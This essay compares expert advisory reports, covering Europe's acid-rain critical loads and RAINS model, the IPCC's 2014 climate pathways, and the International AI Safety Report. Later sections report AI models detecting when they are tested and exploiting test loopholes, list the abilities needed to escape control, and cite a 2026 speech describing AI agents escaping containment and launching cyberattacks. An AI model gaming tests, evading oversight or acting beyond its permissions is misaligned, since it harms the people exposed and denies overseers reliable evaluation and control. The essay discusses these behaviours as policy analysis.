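In 1990 about 30% of Europe's ecosystems were receiving more sulphur than their critical loads. Negotiators soon learned that they could not get every square below its load, so they needed to know what each partial improvement would cost and who would have to make it. They turned to RAINS, a computer model that the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria had been developing since 1983. Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, describe how it works, and both led its development. In outline, the steps are:

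1. Estimate each country's future emissions from its energy use and farming.
2. List the measures that would reduce them, with the cost of each.
3. Calculate where the wind will carry what remains, square by square.
4. Compare the deposition in each square with its critical load.
5. Set a maximum deposition for every square, and search for the cheapest combination of cuts across Europe that respects all of them. What each country may still emit is its ceiling.

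Negotiators set the level of ambition in the last step and expressed it as gap closure. The gap is the difference between the pollution that fell on a grid square in a base year and that square's critical load. Gap closure is the percentage of the gap that governments want to remove.

Take an invented square with a critical load of 300 units and a deposition of 1,300, so that the gap is 1,000. Country A emits 350 kilotonnes of sulphur dioxide, and each kilotonne adds 2 units to the square. Country B is further away and emits 600 kilotonnes, each of which adds 1 unit. A can cut its first 200 kilotonnes for €1,000 a tonne, but the rest cost €4,000 a tonne. B can cut 300 kilotonnes at €1,500 a tonne and has no further options. The cheapest plans are these:

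| Gap closure | Deposition allowed | Ceiling for A (kt) | Ceiling for B (kt) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 900 | 150 | 600 | €200 million |
| 60% | 700 | 150 | 400 | €500 million |
| 80% | 500 | 100 | 300 | €850 million |
| 100% | 300 | 0 | 300 | €1,250 million |

A's cheap measures come first because they benefit the square most per euro. B's come next, although A could still cut further. If the two countries instead cut by the same percentage, reaching 700 units would cost about €577 million. Closing the gap completely would require A to stop emitting. The arithmetic provides no basis for choosing one row over another.

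The negotiators had been planning a uniform cut of 60% per country. Hordijk and Amann estimate that targeted cuts save several billion euros a year. They also admit that equal cuts look fairer, and that negotiators took some time to give up the idea.

### What governments signed in 1994

After comparing scenarios, the negotiators took a 60% gap closure, measured from 1990, as their starting point. The negotiations produced the convention's second sulphur protocol (1994), usually called the Oslo Protocol. Its long-term aim is to keep sulphur deposition within critical loads "as far as possible, without entailing excessive costs", though the protocol does not define which costs are excessive.

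The treaty puts the scientists' map of critical sulphur deposition in one annex and the governments' national ceilings in another. The ceilings are obligations, but Article 10 makes the map only "recommendatory" (Irish Treaty Series, 2008). Some countries accepted looser ceilings than the 60% plan required of them and promised only to make every effort to take on stricter ones later.

A Finnish environment official, Sirkka Hautojärvi, told the conference that led to Raitio and Kilponen's volume that the signatories would not fully reach the 60% target. Russia had listed a cut of only 38% and declined to give separate figures for its regions near the Finnish border. Under the scenario used as the basis for the protocol, 7% of ecosystems would still have received too much sulphur. Hettelingh's team calculated that the agreed ceilings would leave about 10% of ecosystems with too much in 2010.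 Anyone could see how far the governments had fallen short because the scientists had published the limits separately.

On the scale of prescription, a critical load is a warning sign and the RAINS scenarios are a map of options, like the one the IPCC later attempted for climate goals. The scientists have sometimes gone further and made recommendations. *Critical Limits for Acidification and Nutrient Nitrogen* (2024), a report from Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, describes the convention's mapping programme as using critical loads to recommend emission reductions. But those recommendations start from an aim that governments had already written into a treaty.

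### Four pollutants at once

Nitrogen was harder to deal with than sulphur. Ammonia from farms and nitrogen oxides both acidify and over-fertilise soil, and nitrogen oxides also help to form ozone near the ground. For the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, IIASA therefore extended RAINS to cover sulphur, nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds, which also help to form ozone. Governments could set a gap closure for each kind of harm and ask for the cheapest set of emission ceilings that achieved them all.

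UNECE's *Integrated Assessment Modelling* (1999), a progress report from the UN commission that hosts the convention, lists the targets in the scenario that guided the talks:

- 95% for excess acidity, but 85% in parts of southern Norway
- 60% for excess nitrogen
- 67% for ozone that harms health
- 33% for ozone that harms plants

The plan would have cost about €8.5 billion a year. Giving every European the same emissions allowance would have cost €6.4 billion more and left people's exposure to ozone 32% higher. Governments accepted the plan as a guide on the understanding that it did not bind them to its level of ambition. The modellers did not claim to know the right level. Their estimates of benefits left out many kinds of damage, so they could not show where further cuts would stop being worth the money.

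A French expert thought the method's gap-closure targets were arbitrary and too strict, given how uncertain the model was. Other experts replied that it was the best basis available, and that governments should review their decisions within about five years rather than delay them. A correction to one country's soil data could also change a neighbour's costs considerably. After the convention had approved the critical-load data, Slovak experts raised the figures for their most sensitive ecosystems. With the new figures, the cheapest plan had Poland cutting its sulphur emissions by 65% instead of 76%.

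Grennfelt and colleagues report that Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by at least 80% from their peak, while ammonia emissions are down by only 20–30%. *A probe into the acid deposition mitigation path in China* reports that sulphur dioxide emissions in Europe and the United States have fallen by over 90% since 1980, and nitrogen oxide emissions by over 60%.

The protocols were not the only cause of the fall in Europe's emissions. Eastern Europe's emissions fell substantially only when its industry collapsed around 1990. The United States cut sulphur dioxide emissions by roughly 80% between 1980 and 2015 with a trading scheme for power stations, without basing its strategy on a model like RAINS. Critical loads probably did more to make Europe's cuts cheaper and better targeted than to cause them.

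### The choices inside the maps

Broadly, scientists set the limits and politicians chose how far to go, but setting the limits also involved judgment. The definition refers to "significant" harm to "specified" parts of the environment, so someone had to choose which parts to specify. The maps covered mostly forests, lakes and streams. There is still no method for the sea, according to *Assessing the costs and environmental benefits of IMO regulations*, a study of shipping in the Baltic.

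The 95% figure was also a choice. Hettelingh's team noted that one could pick another level of protection, and a stricter one would have lowered the limits and widened every gap. The same team doubted whether it made scientific sense to give sulphur its own critical load, since an ecosystem reacts to acid whatever the source. They did it anyway because the treaties dealt with one pollutant at a time, and they divided the load roughly by each pollutant's share of the acid.

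Under the Oslo Protocol's definition, significant harm does "not occur" below the critical load. Experts whose proposals appear in a document from UNECE (2000) wanted the definition to say instead that harm "may occur" above the critical load, which would not guarantee safety below it. They also asked for better guidance on choosing the chemical criteria, because countries were not all using the same ones.

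The most serious omission was probably human health. Hordijk and Amann write that the Oslo and Gothenburg agreements overlooked fine airborne particles, which they estimate shorten the average European life by more than nine months. The early protocols grew out of worries about fish and trees, and because the model was built around ecosystems, harm to people's lungs was slow to get attention.

*Separating analysis from politics*, an article on the European negotiations, finds that critical loads involved many of the same uncertainties and political decisions as cost-benefit analysis, but that people saw them as less value-laden. That reputation was somewhat undeserved, but it was useful because governments that would have fought over the monetary value of a dead lake could agree on a map of critical loads. The scientists did not hide the main choice, though. The heading of the protocol's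 table of critical loads gives the percentile they used, so a delegate who wanted a different level of protection could ask for it.

### What made it work, and what AI lacks

The damage was visible and measurable. Fish had vanished from thousands of lakes, and politicians could visit the experimental sites where researchers were tracking the causes. Scientists understood the chemistry well enough to calculate a limit from a soil sample. AI evaluators can measure what a model does in a test, but they have no comparable way to estimate expected deaths from a score. Much of the harm that governments most want to prevent has not happened yet, so researchers cannot check their estimates against it.

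A deeper difference is that a critical load assumes an ecosystem can absorb some pollution without significant harm, so scientists can set a limit without deciding how much harm is acceptable. Some dangerous AI abilities may have a similar level, below which a model gives an attacker no real help. But if risk rises smoothly with ability, as in the example of the three governments, no level is harmless, and setting a limit requires choosing how much harm to tolerate.

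The convention also had shared data from a monitoring programme that began in 1977 and has had its own funding protocol since 1984. Each country calculated its own critical loads by a common method, so each had its own experts who understood the maps. AI developers, by contrast, hold much of the best evidence about their own models and test them in different ways. This gap is the easiest to close, because governments could require common tests and fund a body to collect the results.

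Finally, everyone used one model and largely trusted it. IIASA had funders in both East and West, its staff came from many countries, and governments could check the data about themselves. Hordijk and Amann created the model, so they aren't neutral about it, but governments did keep using it for later agreements. No AI risk model is as widely used and trusted. Such a model would also have to keep up with a faster-moving subject. With acid rain, governments signed the first treaty based on critical loads 27 years after Odén published his warning in 1967.

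## The IPCC's 2014 report: mapping routes to several climate goals

European negotiators on acid rain could look up what each level of ambition would cost and which countries would have to pay. In April 2014 the IPCC attempted the same for the global climate in *Climate Change 2014* (2015), a report by Working Group III, which assesses ways of cutting emissions. Its preface compares the group's scientists to cartographers, who draw the routes and leave the choice of destination to others. The report is a conditional pathway map, which sets out what reaching each of several possible goals would require and cost, without choosing among them.

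### Why goals and means belong together

The economist Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, later published the theory behind the map with the philosopher Martin Kowarsch. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) rejects two older models of what expert advisers should do. In the technocratic model, experts work out and recommend both the best goal and the best means. In the decisionist model, politicians choose the goal, because goals depend on values, and experts then look for the most effective means, a choice that supposedly depends only on facts.

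Under the technocratic model, a recommendation contains value judgments that its readers may not see, so a government that likes the recommendation can claim that science requires it. In the German essay *Ausbruch aus dem stahlharten Gehäuse der Hörigkeit* (2015), Edenhofer and Kowarsch trace this worry to the sociologist Max Weber, who saw a danger in experts presenting their proposals as if there were no alternative.

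Edenhofer and Kowarsch also object to the decisionist model, which looks safer and is close to what many people think the IPCC does. They argue that experts cannot keep values out of the search for means either, since words like "efficiency", "risk" and "development" imply judgments about what matters. Means also have consequences of their own, so politicians who fix a goal before they know what it involves may choose one they would otherwise have rejected. Experts who only look for ways to reach that goal have no occasion to tell them so.

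Their example is bioenergy, which means burning plants for fuel. Suppose a government wants to keep warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible, and introduces a carbon tax and subsidies for renewable energy. Power companies switch to bioenergy on a large scale, and at first the plan works. But farmers clear land for fuel crops, which releases carbon and undoes part of the gain. The air also gets cleaner, which nobody had listed as a goal. Food prices may rise, because fuel crops compete with food crops for land. The government now has to add food security to its goals and weigh it against the others. It might choose a costlier route to 2°C or decide that 2°C is too strict.

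This approach comes from John Dewey, the American pragmatist, who held that people can judge a goal only in light of the consequences of the means used to reach it. Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore call their version the pragmatic-enlightened model. Researchers and the people affected first define the problem together. The researchers then explore several goals, with the means, costs and side effects of each. Outside the assessment, the public debates the results and politicians decide. Once a policy is in force, researchers study its effects, and the next assessment starts from their findings.

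One attraction of the model is that scientists need to agree only that the description of each route is sound. Two economists who disagree about whether limiting warming to 2°C is worth the money can therefore sign the same report.

Someone still has to choose which routes the report maps. Edenhofer and Kowarsch quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". They propose involving policymakers and other interested groups in the choice, and including routes that political opponents favour. Someone must then decide whom to invite, which partly recreates the problem. But a report that maps several routes is harder to abuse than a recommendation, because when a minister claims that there is no alternative, critics can point to one in the same report.

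### A database of 1,200 futures

The working group collected about 1,200 scenarios from 31 modelling teams through an open call. Roughly 300 were baselines, which assumed no new climate policy, and 900 included efforts to cut emissions. Each scenario is one run of a computer model that links the economy, energy use and farming to the climate. Most of the models calculate the cheapest way to meet a given limit.

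The IPCC's 2014 report sorted the runs by the concentration of greenhouse gases in 2100, measured in parts per million (ppm) of CO₂-equivalent. This unit expresses the combined effect of all the gases, and of other influences such as airborne particles, as an amount of carbon dioxide. The level in 2011 was about 430 ppm. The report then used a simple climate model, checked against more complex ones, to estimate how likely each group of runs was to stay below various temperatures. Nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond to a given concentration, so the report gives each category a likelihood of meeting the 2°C limit.

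In the baselines, concentrations reach 750 to more than 1,300 ppm, and the central estimates of warming by 2100 are 3.7 to 4.8°C. These are the main alternatives, with median costs:

| Concentration in 2100 (ppm) | Chance of staying below 2°C | Emissions in 2050, compared with 2010 | Consumption lost in 2030 | In 2050 | In 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 450 | at least 66% | 41–72% lower | 1.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
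| about 500 | about even, or better if concentrations never pass 530 | 25–57% lower | 1.7% | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| about 550 | below 50% | 47% lower to 7% higher | 0.6% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| 580–650 | below 50% | 38% lower to 24% higher | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |

A government that raises its target from 450 to 550 ppm saves 1% of consumption in 2100, but the chance of keeping warming below 2°C falls from at least two in three to less than one in two. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the government thinks a warmer world would be.

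The costs are also much less certain than the medians suggest. For 450 ppm, the central range of estimates for 2100 runs from 2.9 to 11.4%, which is wider than the gap between the top and bottom rows. None of the figures includes the benefits of avoiding climate damage, which a different working group assesses. A finance minister could therefore see what each goal would cost but not what damage it would avoid. Edenhofer and Kowarsch wanted the IPCC to merge the two groups' work for this reason, so that it could fully compare worlds with 1.5, 2 and 3.5°C of warming.

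### The 450 ppm row, worked through

The 4.8% loss in 2100 is relative to baselines in which world consumption grows by 300% to more than 900% over the century. If consumption is 100 today, climate policy reduces its level in 2100 from 400 to about 381, or from 1,000 to 952. Annual growth falls by a median of 0.06 percentage points, from a baseline of between 1.6% and 3%. At those growth rates, the world reaches any given level of consumption two or three years later than it otherwise would.

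These figures assume that every country starts cutting at once, that the whole world has a single carbon price and that all the main technologies are available. None of this was likely in 2014. The report therefore also estimates how much the total cost up to 2100 would rise without certain technologies:

| Restriction | Extra cost at 450 ppm | Extra cost at 550 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| No carbon capture and storage | 138% | 39% |
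| Bioenergy limited to 100 exajoules a year | 64% | 18% |
| No new nuclear plants beyond those under construction | 7% | 13% |
| Solar and wind limited to 20% of electricity | 6% | 8% |

Carbon capture and storage means trapping carbon dioxide at a power station or factory and burying it. Without it, the median estimate of a programme's cost rises by 138%. But that median comes from only four scenarios, with increases ranging from 29% to 297%. The true increase is probably higher, because many models could not meet the 450 ppm target when key technologies were missing, and failed runs produce no cost estimate to include.

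Delay also raises costs. The report estimates the increases for 450 and 500 ppm together. If the world makes no extra effort until 2030, but emissions that year stay at or below 55 billion tonnes (they were 49 billion in 2010), costs are 28% higher from 2030 to 2050 and 15% higher in the second half of the century. If emissions in 2030 exceed 55 billion tonnes, the increases are 44% and 37%. The panel gives governments a rough estimate of the cost of waiting but does not tell them not to wait.

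The IPCC's 2014 report contained little evidence on limiting warming to 1.5°C, although the UN climate convention had asked for evidence on this goal as well as on 2°C. Only a few studies had explored it, and nobody had yet compared results from several models. The report described the existing scenarios, which involved immediate action, low energy demand and a rapid expansion of every available technology, but it could not list their costs. A panel that only reviews existing research can map only the routes that somebody has already studied. Governments still adopted 1.5°C as an aspiration the following year.

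### Carbon removal

In most routes to 450 ppm, the concentration rises above that level and then falls. To bring it down, the models rely heavily on planting forests and on bioenergy with carbon capture. Plants absorb carbon dioxide as they grow, a power station burns them, and its operators bury the carbon dioxide instead of releasing it. In principle this removes carbon dioxide from the air, but in 2014 nobody had tried it at close to the scale in the models.

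*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) traces how such an untested technology entered the report's pathways. In 2006 the IPCC decided to stop producing its own scenarios and leave that to modellers, so that it would only assess knowledge, not create it. At a meeting in September 2007, experts discussed a small set of standard pathways for climate researchers to share. They disagreed about whether the lowest should end the century with 2.9 or 2.6 watts of extra heating per square metre. Only one team had produced a 2.6 pathway, and even that team doubted that it was technically feasible.

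Malte Meinshausen, Bill Hare and other participants argued that leaving out the lower pathway would itself be policy-prescriptive, because it would keep governments from considering that future. The IPCC agreed to include the pathway if it passed a technical review. A committee examined the assumptions, logic and calculations, and modellers reproduced the result four times, each time relying on bioenergy with carbon capture. The committee acknowledged that the assumptions would be "very challenging to achieve", but the pathway met its criteria, so the IPCC included it.

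Beck and Mahony argue that this gave a speculative technology the IPCC's authority and made it look like a normal policy option, perhaps in place of deeper emissions cuts now. In *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics*, they note that the IPCC's 2001 assessment classed carbon capture as geoengineering, the next classed it as ordinary mitigation, and the 2014 report put bioenergy with carbon capture under mitigation too. Relying on later removal also favours today's high emitters, who can do less now, and leaves the work of removing carbon to future generations.

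Meinshausen and Hare's argument is still hard to answer. If the map had omitted the 2.6 pathway, governments might have concluded that 2°C was already out of reach, and the omission would have been at least as political as including the pathway. The working group also did not hide the problem completely. It warned in the summary that the availability and scale of carbon removal are uncertain, and its table of restrictions shows how much more expensive the 450 ppm goal becomes without carbon capture.

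That table leaves out the case that worries critics most, in which the world emits freely until 2060 because it expects to remove the carbon dioxide later, and then finds that it cannot. In the table's scenarios without carbon capture, the models exclude the technology from the start, so they can meet the limit in other ways. Europe's national science academies warned in 2018 that unrealistic expectations of carbon removal could do irreversible damage if the technologies failed. A more useful map would have shown how much warming such a failure would cause.

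Beck and Mahony also claim that the pathway made the Paris goals politically possible by giving evidence that 2°C was still feasible. It probably helped, but the European Union had adopted the 2°C limit in 1996, long before any of these models relied on carbon removal to reach it. The pathway may therefore have done more to preserve an existing goal than to create a new one.

The IPCC has accepted part of the criticism. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a climate scientist who co-chaired another working group in the next assessment, said the 2014 report had included negative emissions "not in a fully transparent way". For the 2018 report on 1.5°C, the IPCC planned to assess whether the technologies that modelled pathways rely on were feasible, and what finance, governance and changes in behaviour they would need.

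### Value choices inside the models

Havstad and Brown, who criticised the IPCC's claim to neutrality, also have a more general objection to mapping. In *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising* (2017), they argue that scientists cannot escape inductive risk by deferring every value-laden decision to policymakers. Many of these decisions are part of the models, and modellers have to make them before there are any results to map.

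Choosing a discount rate, which determines how much future costs count compared with present ones, involves ethics as well as economics, because a low rate gives much more weight to the people who will be alive in 2100. The 2014 report discounts the total costs in its table of restrictions at 5% a year. At that rate, a cost of $100 in 2100 counts as about $1.60 in 2015. At 1% it would count as $43. The models also usually add up monetary losses without accounting for who bears them, although the summary acknowledges that some ethical theories would give more weight to the losses of the poor.

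A panel could publish its results at two discount rates, or with two versions of any other single assumption. But covering every combination of ten such choices would take 1,024 versions of the map, more than any minister would read.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch do not claim that a map can be free of values. They ask researchers to disclose disputed assumptions, and the preface says the report will mark them. This works only if the right people have a say in which assumptions count as disputed. If nearly all modellers favour a single global carbon price, none of them is likely to list it. Brown and Havstad, in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, argue that a public institution such as science must trade authority against autonomy. On that view, modellers who want governments to rely on their maps should give outsiders some say in what goes into them.

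Deferring too much is also a danger. Frisch (2020) argues in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets* that scientists who hedge when they should give their judgment are shifting their responsibility onto others. A modeller who doubts that bioenergy with carbon capture will ever work at scale should tell governments so, not just give them costs with and without it. The philosopher Francesco Nappo warned in 2026 that policymakers may also expect things from these collections of scenarios that modellers cannot supply.

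Havstad and Brown are right that a panel can never defer every choice. But some hidden choices affect the results far more than others, and a panel can find out which by changing them one at a time. Excluding carbon capture more than doubles the cost of meeting the 450 ppm goal, while excluding new nuclear plants adds 7%. A panel that can show only a few versions of its map should vary the assumptions that change the results most and explain why it fixed the rest.

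### What governments cut in Berlin

The graph of emissions by countries' income, which governments removed from the summary in Berlin, was accurate, but its grouping of countries had political consequences. The 1992 climate convention separates developed countries, which it lists in an annex and expects to lead, from all others. Sorting by income separates fast-growing economies such as China from the poorest countries and shows how much those economies contributed to the recent growth in emissions. Some governments feared that this would bring a new division of responsibility into the talks that led to Paris. They could fairly point out that sorting the same data in other ways, such as by emissions per head or total emissions since 1750, would put more of the blame on the older industrial countries.

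Under Edenhofer and Kowarsch's model, the summary would present several groupings of countries side by side in a dispute like this, but governments chose to include none. The approved section on past emissions breaks them down by gas, economic sector and causes such as population and economic growth, but not by group of countries. Elsewhere, the summary retains a statement that countries' past and future contributions "are different".

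Beck and Mahony cite a related complaint by David Victor, a political scientist who helped draft the summary, that the IPCC's reluctance to discuss politics had hidden who would win and who would lose. This was a serious omission from a map of policy options, since governments negotiate mainly about who pays. Edenhofer and Kowarsch themselves want assessments to identify each policy's winners and losers.

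Some awkward material remained in the summary after the approval session. The summary still states, with high confidence, that most scenarios for cutting emissions reduce the revenues of major coal and oil exporters, though it does not name any. It also still includes the table of costs, perhaps because the table gives only world totals. The emissions of each income group are still in the report's longer Technical Summary, which governments did not have to approve line by line.

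## The International AI Safety Report: evidence without recommendations

Governments do not vote on the text of the International AI Safety Report, so they could not have cut a graph from it as they did from the IPCC's summary in Berlin. They nominate experts who comment on the drafts, but the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is ultimately responsible for the report's content.

### A mandate from Bletchley Park

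The report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and the 29 countries represented there, including the United States and China, agreed to support a review of research on the most advanced AI models. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) specified that the review would summarise existing research and inform policy, but would "not make policy or regulatory recommendations". The UK asked Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair it.

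The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The chair decides the scope, picks the writers and settles the wording. The participating governments and the UN nominate the members of an advisory panel, which meets at least twice to discuss drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and anyone who still objects can ask for a dissenting note in a footnote or appendix. The writers must show where experts agree, and where and why they differ. They may cite work that has not passed peer review, because the field moves fast.

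The series now has five instalments:

| Date | Edition | Content |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | A first version, in the month of the Seoul summit |
| January 2025 | First full report | Nearly 300 pages by 96 experts, on risks ranging from biological attacks to copyright infringement |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and what they mean for biological, cyber and oversight risks |
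| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and companies' risk management |
| February 2026 | Second full report | A narrower review of "emerging risks", with over 100 experts |

The updates exist because a yearly report was too slow. Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2025* that significant changes can occur within months, sometimes weeks. The UK now provides the secretariat jointly with Bengio's institute in Montréal, and the UK government (2025) has agreed to continue until the report has a permanent international host.

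The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that its writers jointly had full discretion over the content and that the advisory panel gave only technical feedback. Its conclusion calls the report "not prescriptive about what should be done". The panel had nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, although many American academics helped write or review the report.

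### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 report's stated aim is to help policymakers with the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain new abilities within months, while researchers need much longer to find out how those abilities affect society. Governments that act early may adopt useless or even harmful measures that are hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

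The report contains an example of each drawback, though it does not present them as a pair. Some existing rules base the precautions a developer must take on how much computing power went into training its model. Developers have since learned to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when answering a question. A training threshold does not count that extra computing, so it may miss models that its drafters would have wanted to catch.

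Research on biological weapons shows the risk of waiting to act. Early experiments on whether AI helps novices found little or no effect, and a government relying on them would have concluded that it had nothing to do. But the experiments were small, their participants may not have been typical, and newer models soon made the results obsolete. In a more recent experiment, models without safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Researchers still need larger studies to confirm this.

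Waiting may not produce better evidence. Reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often detect when they are being tested and more often exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers also keep much of what they know to themselves. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the UN Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, described the same problem in July 2026, warning that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act has passed.

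The word "dilemma" suggests that acting too early and waiting too long are about equally harmful, which is unlikely to be true of every risk. A parliament can repeal a clumsy rule about chatbots, even an entrenched one, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, after publishing them. The 2026 report warns about both entrenched measures and irrevocable releases, but leaves readers to decide which mistake would be worse in each case. Its mandate would have allowed it to sort risks by how easily governments could correct an error in either direction.

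### What the 2026 report contains on thresholds

Bengio and colleagues define risk thresholds or tiers as limits, in numbers or words, that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks and trigger some action when a model exceeds them. A model's capabilities, impact, computing power and reach may all help determine a limit. This definition combines what a model can do with how much harm somebody is willing to accept, which Koessler and colleagues treat separately. Most of the examples the report then gives are capability thresholds.

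Nearly all of these examples come from companies. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier. Most of the frameworks rest on if-then commitments. For example, if tests show a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will tighten security, control who can use the model and monitor its use in real time.

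The 2026 report compares 12 developers' frameworks in a long table. These entries show how much the promises differ:

| Developer | Tier | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Add safeguards and security controls |
| OpenAI | Critical | Halt further development until safeguards meet a set standard |
| Meta | High | Do not release |
| Meta | Critical | Stop development |
| Microsoft | High or Critical | Review further and reduce the risk |
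| NVIDIA | 5 out of 5 | Have an independent committee approve a detailed risk assessment |
| Anthropic | Safety Level 3 | Meet the company's Level 3 standards for deployment, security or both |
| Anthropic | Safety Level 4 and above | Not yet defined |

Meta promises to withhold a "High" model, whereas OpenAI may release one with extra safeguards, as it did with ChatGPT Agent in 2025. The two companies define "High" differently, so this does not make Meta stricter. To turn these promises into a common rule, a government would first have to find out which tiers describe the same danger. It would also have to keep checking, because companies revise their frameworks. Anthropic moved to a new version of its framework in the month the report appeared.

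In 2025, three companies applied stronger safeguards without knowing whether their models had crossed a threshold. OpenAI treated two models as "High" as a precaution, although it lacked definitive evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had reached the threshold. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk. These are cases of inductive risk, because the companies had to decide how much doubt was enough to justify safeguards. They chose to act when they could not show that a model was below the threshold.

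The International AI Safety Report notes that companies' frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk, unlike the rules for aviation and nuclear power. There is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model, and no standard outside audit of whether companies follow their frameworks. Some companies consider only marginal risk, meaning how much a new model adds to the danger from existing technology. Under that approach, every model in a long series could pass while the total risk kept growing.

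The problem is worse for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only with extreme effort or loss. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how likely a model must be to undermine control before compulsory safeguards are justified. Even if governments agreed on such thresholds, it would be hard to tell when a model had crossed one, because several abilities could interact in ways that researchers do not yet understand. Bengio and colleagues suggest no thresholds themselves, and they expect views of acceptable risk to vary between regions.

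### Does it recommend anything?

Most of the report is at the first step of the scale of prescription. A typical finding is that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Readers who accept that figure can still disagree about what to do.

The chapter on loss of control also names warning signs. To escape control, a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and stop people from taking countermeasures, and the International AI Safety Report found early signs of such abilities in current models. Governments can watch for these abilities, but the chapter does not specify how much of each should worry them.

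The report's passage on societal resilience comes closest to mapping options, listing ways to encourage investment in protection, including tax credits, government purchasing, liability rules and insurance. The IPCC's 2014 report connected each route to a goal and estimated its cost. This passage does neither, so a finance minister could not use it to choose between, say, tax credits and stricter liability.

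In one place, the International AI Safety Report makes a recommendation despite the rule against making any. The chapter on cyberattacks warns that broad restrictions on AI could also hold back defenders, and says that "Policymakers must therefore strike a careful balance". It says they should encourage rapid responses to attacks, support open research where it helps defence, and limit the uncontrolled spread of offensive abilities. This advice is so general that almost any government could claim to be following it already, which may be why it passed review.

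Single words can also imply a judgment. The report's conclusion calls current risk management techniques "improving but insufficient". Calling them insufficient presupposes some level of unacceptable risk, which the report does not name. The subtitle of heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* repeated this verdict. Havstad and Brown made a similar observation about the IPCC's claim to neutrality.

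The report's emphasis probably matters more than its wording. The 2026 edition devotes several pages to companies' frameworks but gives red lines a single row in a table, with a remark that they are hard to agree on and enforce. This is partly because companies have published many frameworks and governments have prohibited few uses. The report also includes a passage on doubts about whether the frameworks work. Still, a minister looking for an approach to copy will find much more detail on the industry's.

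India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, appears to have read the report this way. His foreword singles out tests of models, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and if-then commitments as practical approaches. The foreword by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, is about trust, adoption and prosperity and does not mention thresholds. The report recommends no particular threshold, but it makes if-then rules look like the normal way to set one.

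### Faster than the IPCC, with less backing from governments

According to a UK government press release, the rules for the first edition drew on practice at bodies such as the IPCC. The final stages of the two procedures, however, have little in common. IPCC assessments came out in 2001, 2007 and 2014, while Bengio's team published its interim report about six months after the Bletchley summit and two full editions within 27 months of it. The team would have struggled to work this fast if dozens of delegations had been able to delay the report over any sentence.

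Even this pace has not kept the findings current. The 2026 report covers research published before December 2025, and it concluded that AI systems showed only rudimentary forms of the abilities needed to escape control, mostly in laboratories. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, described companies' AI agents that had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks on their own. These incidents go well beyond the laboratory cases in the report, though they are not a permanent loss of control.

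The procedure also handles disagreement differently from the IPCC's, under which a delegation that objects for long enough may get a finding deleted from the summary. Under the rules for the first AI report, an adviser who loses an argument can have a dissenting note added, but the finding stays in. This is better for readers, who see both the finding and the dissent, and it prevents a government with something to hide from quietly removing the most useful lines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all commented on the draft that assessed their frameworks, but none had a veto either.

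The drawback is that no government has committed itself to the findings. The UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* announced the interim report as research "supported by over 30 nations", but their support consisted mainly of nominating an adviser. Advisers are supposed to promote the findings at home, which is a much weaker commitment than the IPCC's line-by-line approval. The United States, which produced nearly two-thirds of the notable AI models of 2024, was absent from the 2026 panel. An approval session would have given its delegates a chance to weaken the passages on American companies, but it would also have given the US government a reason to stand by whatever remained.

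The report depends heavily on its chair, Bengio, who campaigns for action on AI and, under the original rules, also chooses what the report covers and who writes it. Readers who think he exaggerates the danger may suspect that his choices favour his own side. The 2026 report does not support this suspicion on loss of control, the most disputed subject. It includes the view of some experts that loss of control is implausible, and its senior advisers include both Geoffrey Hinton, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such warnings. But even if the report treats each risk in a balanced way, it may not cover the right risks.

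### Critics of the framing and the choice of risks

Within a week of the first full report, Dobbe (2025) argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the report treats safety as a property of AI models rather than of whole systems, which include software, operators, organisations and the rules they work under. Roel Dobbe, who works at Delft University of Technology, draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that has managed hazards in software-based systems for decades. He thinks the AI safety field confuses a reliable model with a safe one. He also objects that the report mentions system safety in the body but leaves it out of the executive summary.

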